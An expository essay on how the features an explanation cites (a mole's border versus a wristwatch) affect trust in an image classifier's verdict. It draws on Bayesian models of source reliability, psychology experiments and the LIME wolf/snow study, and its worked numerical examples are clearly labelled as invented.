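# Relevant and irrelevant reasons: how the features an explanation cites affect trust in its conclusion

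## The wristwatch example and what an explanation can tell its recipient

People seldom accept an important conclusion without asking for the reasons behind it. The answer usually cites features of the case, such as a patient's symptom or a crack in a wall. Many computer systems that classify images or score loan applications now come with explanations of this kind. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds methods for producing them, have long hoped that explanations would make people trust such systems more. Whether explanations do so depends partly on which features they cite.

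In the wristwatch example, an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels a photograph of a mole on a man's forearm "malignant". The explanation might cite the mole's irregular border and uneven colour, or it might cite the man's wristwatch, which is also in the picture. Most people would trust the label more after the first explanation and less after the second.

The example is an illustration, but a plausible one. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that wide-view photographs of skin easily capture body hair and clothing, and that close-ups can include ruler markings. Border and colour are among the ABCDE criteria for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). *SketchXplain* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers through sketches, describes these criteria as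 well established and accessible to lay people.

The *claim* is the conclusion that the explanation is meant to support, here "this mole is malignant". The *recipient* is whoever gets the claim and the explanation, such as the man with the watch or his doctor. The *source* is whoever or whatever makes the claim, here the classifier. In both versions of the example, the same source makes the same claim about the same mole, and a watch is not evidence that a mole is harmless. So why should the recipient believe the claim less after hearing about the watch?

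### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the source

An explanation can supply evidence about the claim. Suppose the man looked at his mole in poor light and missed the ragged edge. The explanation mentions it, he looks again, and now he has a reason to worry that he would have even if the classifier did not exist. The border can play this part because it is a *diagnostic feature*, one that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. (A smooth, regular border is diagnostic too, since it is more common among harmless moles.)

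The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 melanomas and 15 of every 100 harmless moles have an irregular border, so the ratio for an irregular border is 0.60/0.15, or 4. If 20 of every 100 patients in each group wear a watch in the photograph, the ratio for the watch is 1, and the watch is irrelevant to whether the mole is a melanoma.

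Considered only as evidence about the mole, then, the watch should not change the recipient's belief. The drop in belief most likely comes from what the explanation reveals about the classifier. *Source reliability* is how well a source's claims match the truth. A classifier is reliable if it returns "malignant" for most melanomas and seldom for harmless moles. Recipients can rarely check this themselves, but a classifier that relies on borders will probably do better on new moles than one that relies on watches, so learning which feature it used gives them indirect evidence of its reliability.

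This evidence is available even to a recipient who has nothing left to learn about the mole. A dermatologist has usually seen the border before she reads the explanation, so she should not count it twice, but she did not know that the classifier had detected it too. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) gives a similar example. The paper introduced LIME, a method for estimating which parts of an input most influenced a single prediction. In the example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. All of these come from the patient's history, but the list helps the doctor decide whether to trust the model.

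*Shared Interest* (2021) describes a similar case with a real dermatologist, who reviewed a melanoma classifier's outputs with LIME's marks on the images. Where the classifier had correctly identified cancerous lesions from features of the lesions themselves, the dermatologist agreed with it and began to trust it, remarking that "obviously it does a pretty good job". On other images the classifier had relied on the surrounding skin or on artefacts. One expert's remarks are weak evidence about people in general, but in this case the trust came from features the expert could see unaided.

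Learning that a classifier relies on wristwatches bears on every verdict it has returned, whereas an irregular border is evidence about only one mole. The reliance on wristwatches is also surprising, while a recipient who assumed that any melanoma classifier would use the border learns little from hearing that this one did. One might therefore expect a bad reason to lower trust by more than a good reason raises it.

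Experiments with ordinary readers suggest that people revise their view of the speaker as well as the claim when they read an explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, gave 52 people short dialogues in which one character makes a claim, for instance that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. About half the participants also read the character's explanation of how that worked. Participants who read the explanations had an average confidence in the claims of 61.7 on a hundred-point scale, against 51 for those who read the claims alone, and rated the speakers' reliability at 58.4 against 45. Both differences reappeared in a further experiment with 121 people, in which each person answered only one of the two questions so that nobody could copy one answer into the other.

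In Tešić and Hahn's statistical analysis of the first of these experiments, the speaker's perceived reliability accounted for about 90 percent of the explanation's effect on confidence. That figure is probably too high, because readers who find the claim more believable on its merits may also think better of the person who made it, which would produce much the same correlation. The answers about vaccines are in some ways more informative. Of the 30 people who rated the speaker's reliability without seeing an explanation, 11 wrote that the claim matched what they already knew. Although they had learned nothing about vaccines, these 11 rated his reliability highly, at 86 percent on average.

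These experiments used only good explanations, however. Tešić and Hahn think it plausible that a poor explanation would lower confidence in a claim, but they did not test this. Their results support the part of the mole example about the border, but don't show whether citing the wristwatch would lower confidence.

### How a reason can lose its force

The wristwatch explanation lowers belief by removing support for the conclusion, without giving evidence against it. A simpler case works the same way. Someone sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. Then she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall would look red under that lamp even if it were white, so its appearance no longer supports her conclusion. But she has learned nothing that counts against the wall's being red, because a red lamp can shine on a red wall too.

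Information of this sort is an *undercutting defeater*, which removes the support that a reason gave for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. If the person who painted the wall told her that he had used white paint, that would instead be direct evidence against her belief, whatever the lighting.

The watch example works like the lamp example. The recipient had treated the verdict "malignant" as a sign of malignancy, and he now suspects that the classifier would have returned it for any mole near a watch. If the verdict was his only evidence, his belief that the mole is malignant should fall back towards what it was before he heard the verdict, but no lower. Concluding that the mole is harmless would be a mistake, possibly a dangerous one. If he has also seen the mole's ragged border, that evidence is unaffected.

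In practice, the conclusion often loses only some of its support. An explanation may cite only the most influential feature when the classifier used both the watch and the border. The recipient may also know that the classifier has a good record on thousands of earlier photographs. Philosophers disagree about how far such a record can substitute for good reasons.

### What matters, what seems to matter, and what the system used

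So far the recipient has been right about which features are diagnostic. Recipients are often wrong about this, so there are four possible cases, depending on whether a feature is diagnostic and whether the recipient thinks it is.

| | The feature does matter | The feature does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The recipient thinks it matters** | The mole's irregular border | Dried blood on the mole, from a shaving cut |
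| **The recipient thinks it does not matter** | The appearance of the patient's other moles | The patient's wristwatch |

With the border and the watch, the recipient's reaction fits the facts. The other two cases can mislead him. Dermatologists do compare a suspect mole with the patient's other moles, because one that looks different deserves attention. A recipient who does not know this may think an explanation that cites his other moles is mistaken, and lose trust in a sound conclusion. The dried blood misleads in the opposite direction. Any mole bleeds when a razor cuts it, but a recipient who has heard that bleeding moles are dangerous, and does not know about the razor, will find the explanation convincing. In each case the recipient's trust depends on which features he thinks are relevant, so whether the explanation improves his judgment depends on whether he is right about them.

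Answering either question does not show whether the system used the feature. A *plausible explanation* cites features that the recipient thinks matter, so explanations citing the border or the dried blood are both plausible. A *faithful explanation* cites features that the system used. If the classifier used the watch, then the explanation that cites the watch is faithful, however absurd it looks, and the recipient can take it as a useful warning.

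An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision whose explanation cites the applicant's stable employment when the model does not use employment stability. (The paper uses "irrelevant" only for explanations that do not suit the user's needs, such as those with far too much detail, which is a different fault from citing a watch.) People also give unfaithful explanations. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a doctor who recommends surgery on intuition. When the patient asks why, the doctor cites studies that show surgery to be the most effective treatment, because "I just have a strong feeling" would sound wrong coming from a doctor. Even if the studies are real and relevant, the doctor's judgement did not rest on them, so they tell the patient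 little about how good that judgement is.

The reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, occurs in brain imaging. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, shows two scans that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. An explanation tool marked the tumour on one scan and the patient's eyeball on the other. The model was right about the second scan, but a doctor would be unwise to rely on its next classification. According to CHAI, this flaw is common enough in brain-imaging models that developers began digitally removing eyes and skulls from scans before training.

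An eyeball or a watch can influence a classifier because it is a *spurious feature*, one that correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. *Why Should I Trust You?* mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. In the melanoma data behind *Shared Interest*, certain artefacts occurred only in pictures of benign lesions, so a model could use them to classify those pictures correctly. That model would make mistakes in a clinic, where the same artefacts may also appear next to cancers. A feature can thus have a likelihood ratio far from 1 in the training data and close to 1 among patients in the clinic. A recipient who judges a watch irrelevant is judging its likelihood ratio among those patients.

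With images, the explanation is often a *heat map*, an overlay meant to mark the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, such as a red glow along the edge of the mole. A separate method usually produces the map after the classifier has classified the image. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics who object that such methods only approximate the system's actual reasoning. A glow over the wristwatch may therefore mean that the classifier used the watch, or that the method put the glow in the wrong place. In the second case, the recipient loses trust in a classifier that was relying on the mole.

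Even a faithful explanation describes only the system, but recipients easily mistake it for a description of the world. CHAI gives the example of a model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The clinician learns only that the model used blood pressure, but she may be tempted to infer that sepsis has made it drop. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a system refused an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy.

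Some explanations cite no feature. "This mole is malignant because the analysis found it to be malignant" is a *placebic explanation*, which has the form of a reason but no informative content. It gives the recipient no evidence about the mole and no basis for judging the classifier.

### Trust and reliance

Most experiments treat *trust* as the recipient's belief or attitude that the source can be relied on, and researchers usually measure it with ratings, such as a patient giving the classifier six points out of seven. *Reliance* is whether the recipient follows the source's advice, for example by booking a biopsy or staying at home. Trust and reliance don't always match. A man who thinks little of the classifier may still have the mole removed, because being wrong about a melanoma would be much worse than having a small scar. A doctor at the end of a long shift may accept verdicts that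 she would rate poorly if asked.

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust in a system as reliance on it with little or no monitoring. It argues that explanations foster trust only if they justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to check the system less. By this standard, a doctor who reads the wristwatch explanation and starts double-checking every verdict trusts the system less than she did, whatever she reports on a questionnaire.

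Questionnaires can also mix several things together. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), a study designed with clinicians at University Hospital Tübingen, divided trust into components that included perceived reliability and "personal attachment", and one of the statements used to measure personal attachment was that the model was easy to use. A system can be easy to use even if it bases its conclusions on irrelevant features such as wristwatches. To find out whether people relied on the model too much, the researchers had to separate the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong.

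*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) measured trust in classifiers of very different accuracy, both by participants' ratings and by how often they changed their own answers after seeing a prediction. Explanations did not raise rated trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. For the classifier of moderate accuracy, low-fidelity explanations, which reflected its workings poorly, reduced trust, while high-fidelity ones had no significant effect. Participants' ratings also diverged from their behaviour, so a drop in ratings after a bad explanation is weak evidence that people have stopped taking the advice.

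## How cited features change belief: a Bayesian model and its experimental test

The recipient in the mole example is unsure whether the mole is malignant and whether the classifier is any good, and evidence about one can change his belief about the other. Bayesian models describe how these beliefs should change. They treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. If the odds that a mole is malignant are 1 to 4 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become even. Psychologists have partly tested whether people actually reason this way.

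### Instruments that may be guessing

The formal background comes from the philosophy of science. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, asked how test results can confirm a hypothesis when the instrument that produced them is not fully reliable. Their basic model has four variables, each with two possible values. The hypothesis is true or false. A testable consequence, such as a predicted rise in temperature, holds or doesn't, and is more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true. The instrument is reliable or unreliable, and it reports either that the consequence holds or that it doesn't.

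Bovens and Hartmann make the simplifying assumption that an instrument is either reliable, and always reports correctly, or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the facts are. The scientist does not know which kind she has. She initially treats the instrument's reliability as independent of her hypothesis, so until her thermometer gives a reading, learning that it works would not change her confidence in the hypothesis.

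Let *h* be the prior probability of the hypothesis, *r* the prior probability that the instrument is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomizer gives a positive report. Let *p* be the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is true, and *q* its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive report then has probability *pr* + *a*(1 − *r*) if the hypothesis is true and *qr* + *a*(1 − *r*) if it is false, and Bayes' rule gives:

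P(hypothesis | positive report) = *h*[*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*)] / (*h*[*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*)] + (1 − *h*)[*qr* + *a*(1 − *r*)])

The term *a*(1 − *r*) is the chance of getting a positive report from a randomizer. It is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the larger it is, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1 and the less the report supports the hypothesis. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, *h*, *r* and *a* are all 1/2, *p* is 3/4 and *q* is 1/4. A positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8. If the scientist were certain that her instrument was reliable, the same report would raise it to 3/4.

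The report also changes her belief in the instrument. Bovens and Hartmann show that, as a result, if the same instrument reports that a second consequence of the hypothesis holds, the hypothesis can become *less* probable than it was after the first report. This happens when the instrument was probably unreliable to begin with, randomizers mostly give positive reports, and the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. With *h* at 0.5, *r* at 0.2, *a* at 0.9, *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.1, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.500 to 0.513 after one positive report and falls to 0.506 after two. The probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and then below 0.02. As in the wristwatch example, the hypothesis becomes less probable, though only slightly here, because the new information makes it more likely that the earlier report was a guess.

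### The mole example in numbers

The approach needs two changes to fit the classifier. First, the model drops the separate testable consequence, because a classifier's verdict is about the claim itself. Second, the reliable source must be fallible, because even a good classifier makes mistakes. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that Bovens and Hartmann's results concern only instruments that are either perfectly reliable or fully random. In the version below, the reliable source is right 90 percent of the time.

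All the figures are invented. The recipient starts with a 0.3 probability that the mole is malignant and a 0.5 probability that the classifier is reliable. A reliable classifier returns "malignant" for 90 percent of malignant moles and 10 percent of harmless ones, while an unreliable one returns it for 50 percent of each kind. The classifier also cites one feature. A reliable classifier cites a diagnostic feature 90 percent of the time and the wristwatch 10 percent of the time, while an unreliable one cites a diagnostic feature 30 percent of the time and the wristwatch 70 percent. These rates are the same for malignant and harmless moles, so in this model the choice of feature is evidence only about whether the classifier is reliable.

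The table follows 10,000 such cases.

| | All cases | Verdict "malignant" | Verdict, citing a diagnostic feature | Verdict, citing the wristwatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant mole, reliable source | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,215 | 135 |
| Malignant mole, unreliable source | 1,500 | 750 | 225 | 525 |
| Harmless mole, reliable source | 3,500 | 350 | 315 | 35 |
| Harmless mole, unreliable source | 3,500 | 1,750 | 525 | 1,225 |
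| Total | 10,000 | 4,200 | 2,280 | 1,920 |
| **Belief that the mole is malignant** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| **Belief that the source is reliable** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

After the bare verdict, 4,200 cases remain possible and 2,100 of them are malignant, so belief in malignancy rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Belief in the source's reliability falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the recipient has not caught the source in a mistake. Because most moles are harmless, a reliable source returns "malignant" for only 34 percent of patients, while a guessing source does so for 50 percent. The verdict is therefore mild evidence of guessing.

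There is some evidence that people react this way. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) gave participants a series of reports from different sources, all supporting the same claim. When the claim is unlikely (Bovens and Hartmann's example also has a prior of 0.3), the model implies that the first report should lower the source's perceived reliability and further reports from independent sources should raise it again. Participants' ratings followed this U-shaped pattern.

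The explanation changes belief about the mole indirectly, through belief about the source. Reliable sources gave 1,700 of the "malignant" verdicts in the table, and 79 percent of those are correct. Unreliable sources gave the other 2,500, of which 30 percent are correct, the same as the share of all moles that are malignant. The recipient's belief that the mole is malignant is an average of 0.79 and 0.30, with the weight on 0.79 equal to the probability he assigns to the source being reliable. When the source gives only a verdict, that weight is 0.40 and the average is 0.50. Citing a diagnostic feature raises the weight to 0.67 and the average to 0.63. Citing the wristwatch lowers the weight to 0.09 and the average to 0.34.

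The wristwatch thus lowers belief by slightly more than the diagnostic feature raises it. The gap widens if the recipient expects a good reason from almost any source. For example, reliable sources might cite a diagnostic feature 99 percent of the time and unreliable ones 80 percent. Hearing such a feature would then raise belief in malignancy only from 0.50 to 0.53, while hearing about the wristwatch would lower it to 0.32.

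### Why the wristwatch does not take belief below the prior

Belief in malignancy is an average of 0.79 and 0.30, so no explanation can push it below 0.30, however foolish the cited feature. The watch is therefore an undercutting defeater in this model. If reliable sources never cited wristwatches, citing one would prove that the source was guessing, and belief would return to exactly 0.30. In the example, belief falls only to 0.34, because 170 of the 1,920 verdicts that cite the watch come from reliable sources.

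This result depends on the unreliable source being right only as often as a coin flip. If the source did slightly worse, returning "malignant" for 40 percent of malignant moles and 60 percent of harmless ones, the recipient's belief that the mole is malignant would be 0.27 after the wristwatch explanation. He would then have a small reason to think the mole harmless, because the verdict would probably have come from a source that tends to be wrong.

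### Reasons that any source would give

In the example, a diagnostic feature raises trust because reliable sources cite one three times as often as unreliable sources do. If unreliable sources also cited diagnostic features 90 percent of the time, every number in the verdict column would shrink by the same proportion, so belief in malignancy would stay at 0.50 and belief in reliability at 0.40. Citing the wristwatch would also leave both beliefs unchanged, since both kinds of source would cite it 10 percent of the time.

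So a convincing explanation is evidence of reliability only to the extent that unreliable sources have trouble producing one. Such explanations can therefore mislead people when systems fluently cite good reasons for wrong answers. A recipient who still assumes that such systems give good reasons only 30 percent of the time will raise his belief to 0.63 when it should have stayed at 0.50.

### Counting the border twice

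In the opening example, an irregular border had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose for simplicity that the recipient knows the classifier is reliable, and that its verdict raises his belief from 0.30 to 0.79. If he then reads that the classifier relied on the border, he may be tempted to multiply his odds by 4 as well, which would raise his belief to 0.94. That is too high because it counts the border twice. The classifier is right so often because it detects features like the border, so the 0.79 already takes the border into account.

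The error is harder to see when the source may be guessing, because some further increase in belief is then justified. The recipient whose belief is 0.63 after the classifier cited an irregular border now looks at the mole and finds that the border is irregular. He has learned something, since a guessing source might have cited an irregular border when the border was smooth. If reliable sources cite only what is there and guessing sources cite borders at random, his belief should rise to 0.77. Multiplying his odds by 4 would raise it to 0.87.

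People can make the same mistake with several human sources. Madsen and colleagues describe an intelligence agency that comes to believe a foreign country has weapons of mass destruction after receiving many reports of them, then learns that all the sources shared the same flawed approach. In their experiments, participants heard from sources that seemed independent and later learned that the sources had a common background, such as having attended the same school. Participants then revised their estimates of the sources' reliability in the direction that is correct under the model. So people can apparently discount overlapping evidence when someone tells them about the overlap, but with the border, the recipient has to notice it himself.

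### What people infer about a speaker from a claim

Under the model, people judge a source partly by the content of its claims, even when they can't check whether those claims are true. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In one experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through e-mail lists at Lund University, read claims on six topics and rated how convincing each was on a scale from 0 to 10. Then they imagined hearing the same claim from a particular person and rated it again.

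The claim was either expected or unexpected, and the speaker was either reliable or unreliable. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations. In one topic, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict said that one of the best remedies for a severe cough was having lots to drink (expected) or valium (unexpected). Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) list the other topics in an earlier conference paper of the same title. The pairs of speakers for those topics included a professional baker and an oven salesperson working on commission, and a retired meteorologist and a five-year-old with a toy weather station.

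Reliable speakers raised the rating of a claim by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable speakers lowered it by 0.72. In a parallel experiment, 131 people rated the speakers instead, before and after learning what the speakers had claimed. Expected claims raised the speakers' rated reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. The participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false. People who rated those claims on their own gave them an average of 2.96 out of 10, which is low but well above zero.

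Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with 79 participants in each. Reliable speakers raised the rating of a claim by 2.23 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by 1.73. Expected claims again improved the speaker's rating, by 0.51. But unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, and the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. This failure to replicate matters for the wristwatch example, which depends on an odd remark lowering trust.

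A final experiment, with 416 people, gives better support and did not mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing someone make an expected or an unexpected claim and then a neutral one, which they rated. For instance, the nurse who had recommended valium for a cough later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. A third group saw only the neutral claim. Participants rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected remark than after an unexpected one. Compared with seeing no earlier remark, an expected one made almost no difference (0.09 points), while an unexpected one lowered the rating by 0.56 points, though by the researchers' own statistical criterion this second difference was only suggestive. We would expect this pattern if people take sensible remarks for granted and notice strange ones. It also suggests that a strange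 remark can make people doubt the speaker's other claims, much as learning about the wristwatch should make a patient doubt the classifier's next verdict.

The results fit less well with the idea that an unreliable source only guesses. In both samples, people believed a claim less after an unreliable speaker made it than they had before. Collins and colleagues read this as support for Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's rival to Bovens and Hartmann's model. In the rival model, a source can fall anywhere between perfectly reliable and "anti-reliable", meaning that its claims are evidence for their opposites. If people treat a classifier that relies on wristwatches as anti-reliable, they may take its verdict of "malignant" as a sign that the mole is harmless.

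There are two reasons to doubt that the experiments show this. First, participants did not know a claim's source when they first rated it, and they may have given it some credit because it appeared in a university study. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict would then remove that credit. Belief in the worked example likewise falls from 0.50 to 0.34 but stays above the prior of 0.30, so someone who measured it only before and after the explanation might wrongly conclude that the watch was evidence against malignancy. Second, some of the unreliable speakers, such as an oven salesperson on commission, had obvious motives to mislead and were not simply guessing. A melanoma classifier has no such motive, although it could still be systematically wrong, for example if watches were more common among patients with harmless moles.

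### Explanations from experts and laypeople

Collins and colleagues varied the claim and the speaker, but their speakers gave no reasons. Tešić and Hahn used claims with explanations in five experiments, which all covered the same five topics: the end of the Black Death, the growth of China's population despite the one-child policy, how medical workers catch Ebola, Switzerland's armed neutrality in the Second World War, and how vaccines build immunity. The explanations came from an earlier study by Zemla and colleagues, who collected them from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". Readers in that study rated all five as good, with averages between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7.

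In every experiment, some participants read only the claim and others read the claim with its explanation. The table gives their average confidence in the claims, out of 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Speaker | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | None | 58.9 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 52 | Character in a dialogue | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 121 (60 rated confidence) | Character in a dialogue | 53.8 | 69.6 |
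| 4 | 161 | Layperson | 48.5 | 60.5 |
| | | Expert | 67.3 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 959 | Layperson | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| | | Expert | 64.8 | 70.0 |

The first experiment had no speaker. The claim about the Black Death, for instance, appeared only as "one popular belief". Explanations raised confidence by 11 points, about as much as in the second experiment, where characters such as Dave, who talks about the Black Death, gave them. This is a further reason to distrust the estimate from the second experiment that the speaker's perceived reliability accounts for some 90 percent of the effect. If most of the effect depended on what people thought of Dave, one would expect it to shrink when nobody in particular was speaking. (Readers may have imagined a source of their own, so the comparison is not decisive.)

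In the third experiment, explanations raised the speakers' average rated reliability from 52.5 to 62.7. The exception was the speaker on vaccines, whose claim many participants already believed. Participants rated him slightly lower when he gave an explanation.

These experiments could not show whether a speaker's reliability changes belief in a claim, because Tešić and Hahn had only measured reliability. In the fourth experiment they varied it by introducing the speakers as experts or laypeople. Dave was either a senior researcher at an institute for global health or a high school student working on a project. The claim about vaccines came from either an immunologist or a subway operator. Participants believed experts more than laypeople, and believed both more when the speaker gave an explanation. Explanations raised belief by 12 points for laypeople and 6 points for experts, but with 161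 participants this difference could have been chance.

The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with 959 people. Explanations raised confidence by about 11 points when a layperson gave them and by 5 when an expert did, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Confidence was 60.3 when a layperson gave a good explanation, close to the 64.8 when an expert gave none. Tešić and Hahn ran the first four experiments in 2019 and the fifth in January 2023. The results hardly changed, although the participants had lived through a pandemic in the meantime and had probably heard a good deal about quarantines and vaccines.

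The pattern broadly fits the Bayesian model. In the worked example, a diagnostic feature raises belief from 0.50 to 0.63 when the recipient initially gives the source a 0.5 probability of being reliable. If he starts at 0.9, belief rises only from 0.72 to 0.77, because he already trusted the source and had little to learn about its reliability. These gains of 13 and 5 points resemble the 11 and 5 points in the experiment only by coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented. Tešić and Hahn did not fit a model to their data. They call it a plausible conjecture that Bovens and Hartmann's model would predict the result if it included explanations as a further variable.

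The worked example also implies a prediction that these experiments did not test. If the recipient thinks there is only a 0.05 probability that the source is reliable, a diagnostic feature raises belief only from 0.32 to 0.35. Explanations should therefore help most when the recipient is undecided about the source, and less when the recipient completely trusts or distrusts it. The laypeople in the experiments were students and subway operators, whom participants had no reason to distrust, so a fairer test would include a speaker with a record of being wrong.

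The results also may not extend to other claims. The effect on confidence had the same direction for all five topics, but the statistical analysis did not treat those topics as a sample from a larger set. The large number of participants in the fifth experiment therefore provides little evidence about how explanations would work for a sixth topic.

### What the experiments did not vary

Tešić and Hahn did not vary the relevance of an explanation, so their results bear on the rise from 0.50 to 0.63 in the worked example but do not test the fall from 0.50 to 0.34.

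Even the comparison they did make has more than one interpretation. Participants who got an explanation also read a longer text, and people may think better of a speaker who says more. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, a commentary by Hahn on the study by Zemla and colleagues, reports that readers preferred explanations with two causes to those with only one of them. The explanations also described how something had happened, not how the speaker knew it. Dave says that people avoided the infected and that the rich fled to the country, but he doesn't say which records he consulted. When a classifier cites a border, by contrast, that border is supposed to be the basis of its verdict.

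A direct test would keep the claim, the source and the length of the explanation the same and change only whether the cited feature was relevant. The outcome might depend on how technical the irrelevant feature sounded. Tešić and Hahn discuss a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. They also mention a 2012 study by Eriksson in which non-experts rated research more highly when its summary contained an equation that made no sense in context. Tešić and Hahn suggest that the neuroscience may have led readers to think the explanation came from an expert. Under the Bayesian model, this inference would be reasonable if experts really did use such language more often than other people, but mistaken if anybody could add it.

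## Image classifiers that point to the wrong thing: snow behind a wolf and misplaced heat maps

Unlike Tešić and Hahn, researchers who study image classifiers have tested bad explanations as well as good ones, partly because real classifiers often rely on the wrong part of a picture. *UNBOX* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words what a classifier responds to, gives some unplanned examples. A classifier's "daisy" category depended more on the background vegetation than on the flower, and its "space bar" category responded to scenes of typing even when the key was not visible.

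Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed classifier, which called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the photograph, and then checked whether people would notice. This classic example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, where it was one of the tests of LIME.

### How LIME finds the features behind a prediction

LIME varies a classifier's input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings.

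For a photograph, the procedure first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs every copy through the classifier. It gives each patch a weight, so that the weights of the patches still visible in a copy add up to roughly the classifier's output for that copy. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

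Suppose only two patches of a photograph matter, the snow and the animal's muzzle. The classifier gives a 0.90 probability of "wolf" for the full photograph, 0.80 with the muzzle greyed out, 0.10 with the snow greyed out, and 0 with both greyed out. Weights of 0.8 for the snow and 0.1 for the muzzle reproduce all four outputs, so LIME would show the snow as the main reason.

With more patches the fit is only approximate. Let *f*(*z*) be the classifier's output for an altered copy *z*, and let *z*′ be a list of ones and zeros for the patches that are visible or greyed out in it. LIME chooses the weights *w* that make this sum over all the copies as small as possible:

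Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w*·*z*′]²

The term in brackets is the error for one copy. The factor π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a constant, so copies that resemble the original count for more. The explanation therefore describes how the classifier behaves around this one picture and may not hold for others. LIME also limits how many patches can have a weight, since few people could understand an explanation with hundreds of parts.

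To check that LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews. These classifiers used at most ten words from any review, so the researchers knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on average. But LIME can fail on other classifiers. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal this, because the tint is everywhere. And if two patches count only when both are visible, LIME's sum of separate weights will describe the classifier badly.

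### Snow behind the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw the classifier's answers for ten photographs. It got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue.

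| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least seven students stopped trusting the classifier, although its answers were the same as before. This is similar to the wristwatch example, and the result matches the Bayesian model's prediction.

The evidence is thin, though. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, so the drop comes from a handful of people. All of them had probably learned in their courses that classifiers can exploit accidents in the training data, and other people might not have seen why a patch of snow mattered. (Expertise in the subject of the pictures is a separate matter, covered below with the melanoma study.) There was also no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second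 look without LIME's help, and being asked the same questions again may have made them suspect that something was wrong.

The students never saw a good classifier either, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation that marked the muzzle would have raised their trust. Ribeiro and colleagues believe that sensible explanations raise trust even when the classifier's answer is wrong. When a large image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", LIME marked the fretboard, which they considered a reasonable basis for the mistake. They offered this as an illustration and did not test it on users.

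Another of their experiments did include a better classifier, and its participants were not specialists. Both classifiers sorted posts from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One relied on accidental features such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. The researchers trained the other after removing many such features. The first classifier was more accurate on posts from the same discussion groups (94.0 percent against 88.6) but much less accurate on a new collection of websites about religion (57.3 percent against 69.0).

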